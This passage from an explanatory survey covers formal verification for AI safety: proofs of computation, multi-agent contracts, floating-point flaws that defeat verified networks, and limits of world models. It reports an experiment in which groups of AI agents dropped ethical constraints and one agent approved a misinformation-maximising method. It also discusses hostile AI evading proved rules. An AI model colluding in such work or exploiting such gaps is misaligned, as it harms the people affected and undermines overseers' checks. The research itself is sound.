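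The time does not depend on how long the training took, because the protocol proves nothing about the training. Proving every training step would take far longer. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier. *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a University of Waterloo project page by the group behind zkLLM, gives one minute per step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a million steps would take almost two years.

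### Checks between parties that distrust each other

Two proposals would use these techniques to enforce agreements about AI, including between rival states. Neither has been built, and their cost figures are goals or estimates.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes devices that tap the network cables inside a data centre. The inspecting state receives only hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the records. Inspectors later pick random records, which the operator must enter into a sealed environment with no outside connection. Computers there re-run the work and release only the result that both sides agreed to disclose.

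Cankaya prefers re-running to zero-knowledge proofs until the proofs mature. The sealed environment keeps the weights secret, which is the main advantage a proof would otherwise have, but the environment has to be protected by guards and inspections. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, though these figures are targets rather than measured costs.

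The draft relies on deterrence. Parties have no incentive to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain, so an audit that misses most violations may still be enough. However, hardware faults can also cause mismatches. Excusing every mismatch would remove the deterrent, but the agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to measure the usual rate of false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

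In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang apply random checks to training. The trainer commits to the data, the initial weights and the training procedure, and publishes hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds. Independent devices record the traffic between computers, which makes it harder to fake a training run. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the trainer proves in zero knowledge that sampled calculations within those steps were correct.

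Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Most of the added cost comes from making the processors give identical results every time, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. They contrast their figure with an earlier estimate of a roughly 500,000-fold overhead, but this comparison overstates their design's advantage because the 2% to 10% excludes the cost of producing the proofs.

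The design covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only models that use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover the reinforcement learning that developers use afterwards to shape a model's behaviour, including which requests it refuses.

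## Proofs about many interacting agents

A group of AI models can break a shared limit even if every machine runs the intended model and developers have proved that each model meets its specification. Suppose two AI agents run equipment on a power supply that fails above 100 units, and their developers have proved that neither agent ever draws more than 60. Both proofs are correct, but neither specification limits the total. If both agents draw 60 at the same time, the total is 120 and the supply fails.

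The direct solution is to treat the group as one large system and prove the limit for it. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) defines a joint state as one state of every agent combined with one state of their surroundings. If n agents have k states each, there are kⁿ combinations, before counting the surroundings. Ten agents with ten states each have ten billion combinations, and an eleventh such agent multiplies this by ten.

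For agents controlled by neural networks, this growth is in addition to the case splitting described earlier. If ten aircraft each use an ACAS Xu network, a claim about one joint step involves 3,000 ReLU units instead of 300, so an exact proof has up to 2³⁰⁰⁰ cases. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) lists two more difficulties: claims about agents cover many time steps, and an agent with memory bases each decision on earlier ones.

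### Contracts between agents

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids analyzing the joint system by proving a conditional claim about each agent separately. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), which credits the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli, describes each component as having an assumption about its environment and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does.

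A contract of this kind can fix the problem in the power supply example. Before each step, agent A announces the maximum power, *a*, that it will draw in that step.

| Agent | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | draws at most a, and a is at most 60 |
| B | A draws at most a | draws at most 60 and at most 100 − a |

The two draws now add up to at most 100. B can draw up to 40 if A announces 60, and its full 60 if A announces 30. Developers prove one claim about each agent and add the results, without checking the joint states.

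However, B's new guarantee depends on A's announcements, whereas its original limit held whatever A did. The contract must therefore also assume that every announcement reaches B unaltered and before B acts. If B still relies on an old announcement of 30 when A draws 60, the total is 120 again. B also needs evidence that the agent making the announcements is the one with the proof, which a proof of computation could provide. Finally, the guarantee on the total requires that no other agent or process draws from the supply.

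Contracts can fail when two agents each rely on the other. Suppose each agent's contract is "if the other draws at most 50, this agent draws at most 50". If both draw 60, both assumptions are false, so neither agent has broken its contract, and the total is 120. Changing each contract to "if the other agent has drawn at most 50 at every step so far, this agent draws at most 50 at the next step" solves this. If both start at 50 or less, neither can be the first to exceed 50 without breaking its contract. Assume-guarantee reasoning is therefore sound if every assumption follows from another agent's guarantee or from a fact about the surroundings, and no two guarantees depend on each other within the same step.

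Klukas and Neary use contracts to train teams of agents. In one of their examples, a knight, a rook and a king must cross a maze by pressing plates that open gates. Each contract sets a time limit and a required probability of success for one subtask, such as pressing the blue plate. The method assumes that idle agents do not interfere with active ones. This is true in the maze because several pieces can stand on the same square, but in a warehouse a parked robot could block an aisle.

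Klukas and Neary state that a team meets its overall requirement if every agent meets its contract, but they use trial runs to judge whether a trained agent meets its contract. Their teams succeeded in every final evaluation on three benchmarks, and comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. Probabilistic guarantees also weaken as the number of subtasks grows. If a team performs five subtasks in sequence, and each succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from wherever the previous one ended, the team succeeds with probability at least 0.99⁵, or about 95%. With 100 subtasks, the guarantee falls to about 37%.

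### A condition that every step preserves

A shared invariant is a condition on the whole group that is true at the start and that no agent's step can make false. For the power supply, developers could create 100 permits, one for each unit of power. Each permit is either in a common pool or with one agent, and an agent may draw only as many units as it has permits. The invariant is that the pool and the agents together have 100 permits. Taking or returning permits does not change this total, so the agents never draw more than 100 units, whether there are two agents or 2,000. The developers only have to prove that each agent stays within its permits and never creates new ones.

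The argument is sound if the invariant holds at the start, implies the specification and still holds after every possible step of every agent. These conditions are similar to those for a single controller's safety certificate V. With several agents, the possible steps include overlapping ones. If two agents check the pool at the same moment, each may find 100 permits available and take 60, giving them 120 in total. The pool must therefore handle one request at a time.

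### From a few agents to any number

The permit argument covers a group of any size because somebody found a suitable invariant. No general procedure can replace that search, because Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite systems of size n, whether the specification holds at every n. For any single n, a computer can decide this by checking the finite number of joint states.

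Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, describe the usual way to prove such results. It uses a counter machine, a simple computer with two counters that it can raise by one, lower by one or test for zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether any given one halts. A group of n + 1 agents can imitate the machine for n steps. One agent acts as the controller, and each of the others represents one unit of the first counter, one unit of the second, or nothing. The counters cannot rise above n in total in n steps, so n agents are enough to represent them. If the controller does something forbidden when the machine halts, the group is safe at every size exactly when the machine never halts.

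The agents in this proof are very simple, so the difficulty comes from their number and from how they communicate. To test a counter for zero, the controller must be able to detect that no agent represents a unit of that counter, and some forms of communication do not allow this reliably. Bloem and colleagues report that if identical agents can interact only in pairs, an algorithm can decide, for all group sizes, both whether something bad never happens and whether something good eventually happens. If the agents can broadcast to the whole group, an algorithm can decide only the first question.

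For some kinds of groups there is a cutoff, a number c such that the specification holds for every group size if it holds for groups of up to c agents. Bloem and colleagues give these examples, where k is the number of states of each agent:

| How the agents interact | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| They pass a single token around a ring | 2 to 5, depending on the specification |
| An agent may have to wait until some other agent is in a certain state | k + 2 |
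| An agent may have to wait until all other agents are in certain states | 2k + 1 |

The last cutoff requires that an agent can stay in its starting state forever without blocking another. If agents use both kinds of waiting, the problem becomes undecidable again.

A cutoff of c agents is sound only if someone has proved, for that type of system, that c agents can reproduce all the relevant behavior of any larger group. Checking a few small groups is not enough. If each agent draws up to 10 units from the supply of 100, groups of up to ten agents are safe, but eleven agents can overload it. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives a less obvious example, in which an error can occur only with at least 16 agents. Many systems have no cutoff, even for basic properties, according to *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous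 networks* (Horn and Sangnier, 2020).

Cutoffs can also be too large to use. Jacobs and Sakr write in *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* that existing cutoffs are often impractical because they grow with the number of states. With ten states per agent (k = 10), a cutoff of k + 2 means checking groups of up to 12 agents, with 10¹² joint states. If an AI agent's state is a text of 1,000 tokens, k is the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ calculated earlier, and the cutoff is far larger than any group that could exist. Developers could instead describe each agent by a few states, such as idle, waiting and drawing power, but they would then have to prove separately that the real agent always behaves as this description allows.

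### How much agents must communicate to agree

All of these methods require a specification that the whole group shares. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes for people and AI agents to reach such agreement. There are N agents, including the people, and M tasks. Each task has an objective f that gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs, exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree if, for every objective and every two agents i and k,

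|(i's expected value of f) − (k's expected value of f)| ≤ ε

with a probability greater than 1 − δ. The tolerance for error is ε, and δ is the tolerance for failure. For example, if f is the safety of a medical treatment, a doctor who expects 0.80 and an AI that expects 0.75 agree for ε = 0.1. They may both be wrong.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for the hardest combinations of objectives and initial beliefs. However the agents communicate, and however much computing power they have, they must exchange at least on the order of

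M N² log(1/ε)

bits. The number of pairs of agents also grows roughly with N², and log(1/ε) is roughly the number of digits to which they must agree. The tolerance δ does not appear in this bound. With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives:

| Objectives M | Agents N | Tolerance ε | M N² log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.01 | 1,661 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.01 | 3,322 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 6,644 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0001 | 3,322 |

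The bound leaves out a constant factor, so comparisons between rows are more meaningful than the numbers in them. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the communication, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. This formula supports that conclusion only if M, the number of objectives, is enormous. For 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, it gives about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, which computers can exchange in under a second, though people could not. The number becomes unmanageable if every possible state of the world needs its own objective, because a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states.

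A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first work out a shared starting belief and each bit of a message shifts their beliefs only by a limited factor. The minimum is then on the order of

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. With 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion. If ν is 0.1, Dν is about 100 million, while log(1/ε) is less than 7 for ε = 0.01. For these methods, the number of possible situations therefore matters far more than the precision of the agreement.

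Nayebi also proves that agents in this model can always reach agreement, using on the order of M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. He describes the upper and lower bounds as close, up to polynomial terms, for some classes of methods, but those terms can be very large. For ten objectives, five agents and tolerances of 0.01, the second term in the message count alone is about 8 × 10¹⁵.

These results apply to ideal reasoners. For agents with limited computing power, who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, Nayebi's method can take exponential time. In his example with two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, the upper bound on the number of steps exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, though a better method might need far fewer. He also proves a lower bound for methods of this type, which is high when the agents disagree only about something rare. If they disagree about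 one case in a million, they need on the order of a million samples to expect to find it.

Nayebi finds alignment more feasible when the parties agree on a small set of objectives, for which he proposes his five-part specification for corrigible agents. It also helps if they concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety instead of covering every state equally, and if they use any structure in the task that reduces the number of states to consider. Shared starting beliefs help too, because the agents can then skip the stage whose length depends on D.

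The bounds measure how much agents must communicate to agree, not how long it takes to find or check a proof. People might agree after only a few messages that an aircraft network must satisfy a certain property, but a verifier might still run for years without proving it. A computer can also check a certificate in seconds even if people never agree that its specification was the right one.

### Does alignment compose?

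Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned agents need not be aligned. He reasons that if a model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, that alignment must hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If the group needs a separate guarantee, the model's guarantee does not extend to the group. The same problem arises when the group interacts with people and institutions, so alignment has to be established again at every level.

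His evidence includes an experiment on "AI organizations", groups of language-model agents with different roles and a common goal. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations built from the same model. Ten tasks asked a consultancy for a business plan and were based on real cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. One task was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The other two were software projects: a news recommender whose most popular articles tended to be false, and a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

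Another language model scored the business plans for commercial value and for how well they followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations scored higher than single agents on commercial value but 2.92 points lower on the principles, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. Human raters judged 74 plans without knowing which came from organizations, and found a similar difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave organizations an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72.

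Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the agents' messages. Managers divided the work into narrow subtasks, and the agents doing them tended to ignore any constraint the manager had not written down. Agents that objected often had no effect because the others stopped emailing them. In one run of the news project, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the other one anyway.

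The gap depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.483 to 0.045 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, although one scored poorly even as a single agent and the other struggled to work in an organization. They chose tasks in which profit and principles conflict, so the results do not show how often organizations behave worse in ordinary work.

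Nobody had proved anything about the individual agents in this experiment, and Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiment is therefore evidence that safety training may not carry over to a group, not that proved guarantees fail to combine. The power supply example shows that separate guarantees can fail to add up, but that they do add up when developers write them with the total in mind. "Alignment does not compose" is correct only in the sense that composition is not automatic. The constraints lost when managers divided up the work are a similar case, since a contract for each subtask would have had to include them.

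One reply to Großmann is that developers can write specifications for the group itself, at least for narrow shared hazards. For example, "The agents together never draw more than 100 units" is an exact specification, and the permit system meets it for any number of agents. If a controller cuts off any agent that exceeds its permits, developers only need to prove that the controller works, whatever networks the agents use. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

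This works when a formula can describe the hazard and when everything that could cause it passes through a point that someone controls. The news project comes close, because a filter could remove every article that fact-checkers had labelled false, but it would miss false articles they had not labelled. No known formula separates the consultancy's acceptable proposals for cutting a company's staff from the harmful ones.

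## From the proved model to the deployed system

Property 3 for the ACAS Xu networks is a claim about a set of equations. A drone that relied on it would run a program written from those equations on a processor, using data from sensors. The proof would protect the drone only if the program, processor and sensors all behaved as the mathematics assumes. These unproved assumptions are called the trusted base, and they range from how the system does arithmetic to how other aircraft behave.

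### Proofs over real numbers, programs that round

Property 3 holds if the score for "clear of conflict" is above the lowest score at every input in the region. Rounding errors of a millionth make no difference if the gap is always at least 1, but if it shrinks to a ten-millionth at some input, the program may give the forbidden advice there, even though the theorem is true.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such narrow gaps in image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier for ReLU networks. They took a picture that MIPVerify had declared robust and darkened it until it only just passed. They then used the verifier to find the allowed alteration of the picture that came closest to getting a different label, and randomly changed its pixels by about two ten-millionths. In many cases this changed the label,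 although MIPVerify had ruled out any allowed alteration with a different label.

They tried this on 64 pictures with five standard ways of computing the same layers, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is faster than the other methods but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of these. The weights were the same throughout, so whether a guarantee held depended on which library routine did the multiplication.

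CROWN, whose bounds are looser, was less prone to false certification. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit pictures but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were loose enough to cover the rounding errors, but only because the network was an ordinary one. When Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves, they made CROWN certify a false claim too.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network in which rounding changes the result completely. It depends on the sum

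2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴.

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, too few to store 2⁵⁴ + 1, which rounds to 2⁵⁴. The sum 2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴ therefore comes to 0, while 2⁵⁴ − 2⁵⁴ + 1 comes to 1. The network adds the 1 last, so it gets 1 and gives some inputs the other label. The optimisation program inside MIPVerify may add the 1 earlier and get 0, which gives every input the same label. Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 settings with three different optimisation programs, and MIPVerify missed the second label every time. A tiny random change to the weights defeats this construction, but the researchers expect that others exist.

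Slides from the car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026) give an example of how the order of additions alone can change a result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 is 2⁵³, while (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The order depends on the hardware, so a network that contains this sum can behave differently on customers' machines than on the ones engineers used for testing. The slides announce a verifier whose bounds allow for changes of order. Its developers call this capability unique, but in February 2026 they still listed the work as upcoming.

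### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether a cautious method leaves enough slack to make rounding harmless. The method uses the margin m, the lead of the winning score over another score, and a constant L, the most that this margin can change per unit of distance in the input. It certifies a picture at radius ε if

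m > Lε

for every competing label. With m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change.

Murray tested a version of this method that computes in exact fractions. Its developers had formally proved it correct for networks that compute with real numbers. On three ordinary image classifiers, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. His search found none at the radii people use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

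He then altered the networks by adding a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and making the output layer subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly, and L stays the same, so the certificates do too. But 32-bit numbers close to a million are a sixteenth apart, so finer differences between the units disappear before the subtraction. The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.33% of test pictures correctly, compared with 98.40% before, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual radius were false. In similar experiments, Murray refuted 204 certificates for pictures of clothing and 370 for small photographs.

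The remedy is to demand a larger margin. In outline, the new condition is

m > Lε + R,

where R limits how far rounding can shift the comparison anywhere within the radius. Murray's check rejects every certificate that he had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per picture. It costs few certificates on most of the networks, though noticeably more on the one for small photographs. An older verifier, ERAN, also allows for rounding, but at 32-bit precision it lost most of its certificates on most of these networks, because its allowance was so large.

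Simpler remedies have drawbacks. Developers could verify a radius of 0.1 and promise only 0.09999, but Jia and Rinard point out that nothing guarantees that this margin is large enough. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would help only if the deployed network used it too. A third remedy is to design the network so that rounding errors can be removed. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every product is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the total error in a sum stays below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer. The verifier and the program then compute the same sums, but the developers have to train a network that works well with such coarse numbers.

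### Verifying the program itself

Even a proof that correctly allows for rounding applies to an idealised program. The file format developers usually use to exchange networks does not specify the order of additions, so it does not define a single floating-point function. Source code in a language such as C does define one, and tools for verifying C programs already exist.

Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew most of the right answers in advance because they had either constructed the code to have them or tried every possible 32-bit input. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, an incorrect one on 3%, and no usable verdict on the rest, so roughly one in five verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one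 layer at a time.

Manino and colleagues took some of their tasks from the yearly competition for neural-network verifiers and translated them into C. For two of 208 false claims, the known counterexamples no longer worked in the translated program. The researchers had no such test for the claims that verifiers had declared true, so they had to trust the original verdicts.

Developers can therefore choose between two kinds of incomplete guarantee. Verifiers for neural networks can handle millions of parameters but mostly treat the arithmetic as exact, while verifiers for C programs model the arithmetic of the actual code but so far work only on tiny networks. Methods like Murray's partly close this gap because they need only a limit on the rounding error, not an analysis of every operation.

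### Bugs next to the proved code

A program also depends on the code around it. Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs that run on several machines at once, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). The developers of all three had proved the central protocols correct. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in those protocols:

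| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and other programs | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The proofs had still prevented errors in the protocols themselves, which studies do find in unverified systems. The remaining errors were concentrated in the parts the proofs did not cover.

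A neural network has similar connecting code. Suppose the ACAS Xu networks take an angle in radians and the program passes it in degrees. A proof that covers only the networks would still be valid, but the drone would receive useless advice.

The model behind a proof can also leave out a step that matters. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a key. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens published an attack on it called KRACK. After the third message, the phone installs the key, starts a counter, and encrypts each packet with the key and the current count. If the router doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the phone install the same key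 twice, which resets the counter. The phone then encrypts different packets with the same key and count, and someone who knows the contents of one can work out the other.

The key remains secret throughout, so the attack contradicts neither of the proved properties. The proof's model did not specify when a device should install the key. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by preventing devices from reinstalling the key, and this fix was compatible with the original proof.

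### What a proved operating system still assumes

The deployed system also depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to control which programs can read or change each part of memory. If the kernel fails, another program might overwrite the network's weights. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, whose developers proved in 2009 that about 8,700 lines of C behave as an abstract specification requires.

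The proof took about 20 person-years, of which roughly nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Developing the kernel itself had taken little more than two person-years. The proof had about 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C. Even without the reusable tools, it took more than three times as much work per line of code as Beckert and colleagues needed for their sorting program. A kernel's parts share data and can interrupt one another, so a proof about one part often depends on facts about many others.

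The developers publish a list of what the proof assumes. It includes the following:

- The processor and memory work as their manuals describe.
- The short sections in assembly language, which control the processor directly, are correct.
- The code that starts the machine is correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either switched off or trustworthy.

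The proof also does not rule out timing leaks, where one program learns a secret from how long another takes to run. For some processors, researchers have since proved that the compiled machine code matches the C source, so users of those versions no longer need to trust the compiler.

The assumption about memory can fail in practice. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells over and over until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring cells. The program uses only permitted instructions, so this can happen even if the kernel follows its specification. An attacker could use Rowhammer to alter a network's weights after verification.

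Chip designers also use formal proof, mostly on parts of a chip. One team proved a 64-bit division circuit correct in seven and a half hours of computing, which has to be done only once for each design. For whole processors, engineers still rely heavily on simulation. A proof about a circuit diagram applies to the physical chip only if the factory built that circuit and the chip does not overheat or wear out.

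### A model of the surroundings

The trusted base for a sorting program extends little beyond the hardware. The drone has to avoid other aircraft, so proving it safe also requires a description of how they move, such as the simplified one that Bak and Tran used.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a general framework for such proofs that combines a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable in that model, and a verifier, which produces a certificate that others can check. Each part can be more or less rigorous. For instance, a specification may limit the probability of harm instead of forbidding it, and a verifier may compute a bound on that probability without a full formal proof.

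With a probability of harm, the effect of an imperfect model is easy to calculate:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is accurate) + P(the model is inaccurate).

Suppose a proof limits the risk of failure to one in a million if the model is accurate, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The total risk could then be just over 1%. Tightening the proof's limit to one in a billion would barely change that total, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve it. That chance has to be estimated, because no proof can establish it.

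The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI around these ideas. Under its 2024 plan, a powerful AI would design a controller for a task such as balancing an electricity grid, along with a certificate that the risk of specified harms stays below a stated limit. A separate gatekeeper would check the certificate before the controller could run. Users would still have to trust the model of the grid, though not the AI that designed the controller.

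### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made stronger claims for proof in *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that anyone who wants to be sure a highly capable AI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably meet those requirements. Engineers and other researchers have disputed this, and the disagreement is much more about the world model than the mathematics.

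The critics' first premise is that proofs apply to symbols, not physical objects. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check covered software faults, but a broken transistor or an unexpected gust could still have made the landing fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would have left about four-fifths of the risk in place.

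Supporters reply that engineers build bridges from mathematical models, and that the bridges stand for decades or centuries. Engineers could write their design rules in a formal language and have a program prove that each new bridge follows them, so buyers would no longer have to rely on an expert's word. Critics answer that these rules work because the people who apply them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and fails anyway, and a powerful AI would be very good at such searches. A proof of compliance would still have some use, but rules developed for honest engineers need to be much stricter before they can restrain a hostile designer.

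The next two premises are that the most serious dangers are too complex to model, and that the data for such models do not exist. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

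Supporters say that a proof can avoid simulation. A weight on a spring has the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

where m is its mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. Without friction or outside forces, E stays constant, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight moves. The proof takes one line and covers all future time. The car's safety certificate V works in much the same way. But for this kind of proof someone has to find a suitable quantity, and nobody has found one for a human body or a society.

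A more promising reply is to prove something easier. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a safety board, instead of predicting whether the sequence is dangerous. The specification would be "make only signed sequences", which requires a model of the signature check rather than of the human body. Many of the supporters' other proposals have this form, including chips that run only approved programs. The critics' argument about complexity has little force against such devices. However, the board still has to decide which sequences are harmless, and no proof covers that decision.

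Supporters and critics also disagree about how much certainty is enough. Supporters point out that the framework allows probabilities, so it does not require a failure rate of zero. Critics respond that a 1% chance of making a deadly virus is far too high, particularly when people are trying to cause that outcome.

Software has a version of the same problem. Suppose an AI agent sends a series of ordinary queries to an online database and triggers an unknown flaw. To prove in advance that the agent would do no damage, its developers would need a model that included the database, its flaw, and every other system the agent might contact. Omohundro proposes protecting the database instead, by replacing vital software and hardware with versions that provably resist attack. This is a more modest aim than proving an AI safe, and it would leave gaps because a hostile AI could avoid the protected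 systems and act elsewhere.

The critics' last premise is that a proof about a physical machine is hard for anyone else to check. A buyer can verify that a certificate is valid for a design, but not that their machine was built to that design without a hidden backdoor. Proofs of computation help with part of this problem, but they cannot show that a sensor was pointing the right way. Supporters suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when someone opens it, so a machine that still has its keys is probably intact. A proof that this mechanism works would depend on a model of how people might open the machine.

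### When AI writes the proofs

Supporters also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and the evidence supports this. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automated prover fills in many of the steps, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, where they had to write more of the proof themselves. On an older Dafny test, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These tasks are small compared with a kernel, and the models were given the specification for each one.

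A proof checker accepts or rejects an AI's proof just as it would a person's, so false proofs are not a great danger here. If AI could do most of the work on a project like seL4, the 20 person-years might shrink to a small fraction. The proof would still rest on as many assumptions, unless the time saved was used to prove properties of the assembly code or the start-up code as well. Critics add that the hard part of most AI safety problems is the model and the specification, and that there is much less evidence that AI can help with these.

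Murray developed his proofs about rounding with Claude Code and ChatGPT in the proof assistant Rocq, which checked them. He then audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems, because a proof can pass Rocq's check even if the theorem isn't the one its author meant. The axioms concern standard properties of matrices. AI also wrote the Python program that issues the certificates, and nobody has formally verified that program.

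## Why a proved specification may not capture human values

Suppose every assumption in the trusted base is true, so the deployed system really does meet φ. To conclude that the system serves human values, one needs two premises:

1. The system meets φ.
2. Any system that meets φ serves human values.

A proof can show that a system meets a specification φ, but not that every system that meets φ serves human values, because human values have no formal definition. Someone could propose a formula H for human values and prove that every system that meets φ also meets H. That proof still wouldn't show that every system that meets H serves human values.

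Every specification leaves this gap, but its size varies. Anyone who reads the two-part specification for a sorting program can see that it captures what sorting means, but no formula for human values is so obviously right. Agarwal points out that without an agreed formula, calling a system "99% aligned" is meaningless, because there is nothing to measure the missing 1% against.

A second formula can still help if it is closer to what people want. Bak and Tran's requirement that the aircraft stay apart was one such formula for the ACAS Xu networks.

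### A budget with two uses

Suppose a hospital divides a budget of 2 between surgery (x) and cleaning (y), so that x + y = 2. The true value of a division is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, but the specification rewards only ln x. By the true measure, each extra unit of spending on either item adds less than the one before, and a hospital with almost no cleaning is very bad however much surgery it does.

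| Surgery x | Cleaning y | Rewarded: ln x | True value: ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | −1.66 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −3.92 |

A system could have a correct proof that it raises ln x at every step and still move the hospital from equal shares, with a true value of 0, to a true value of about −3.9. The possible loss is unlimited because the reward ln x can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero.

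The error may also be hard to notice at first. If the hospital starts in the top row, with too little surgery, the system's early changes are real improvements, so people may come to trust the specification just before following it starts to do harm.

Setting a minimum for cleaning, such as y ≥ 0.5, fixes this example, because shifting money to surgery can then lower the true value only to −0.29. But the minimum protects only cleaning. Suppose the budget is 3 and the true value also includes ln z, where z is spending on staff training, which nobody thought to list. The system can keep cleaning at 0.5, cut training to 0.01 and spend 2.49 on surgery, for a true value of about −4.4.

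### When an omission does unlimited harm

The hospital example is a simple case of a general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. A machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

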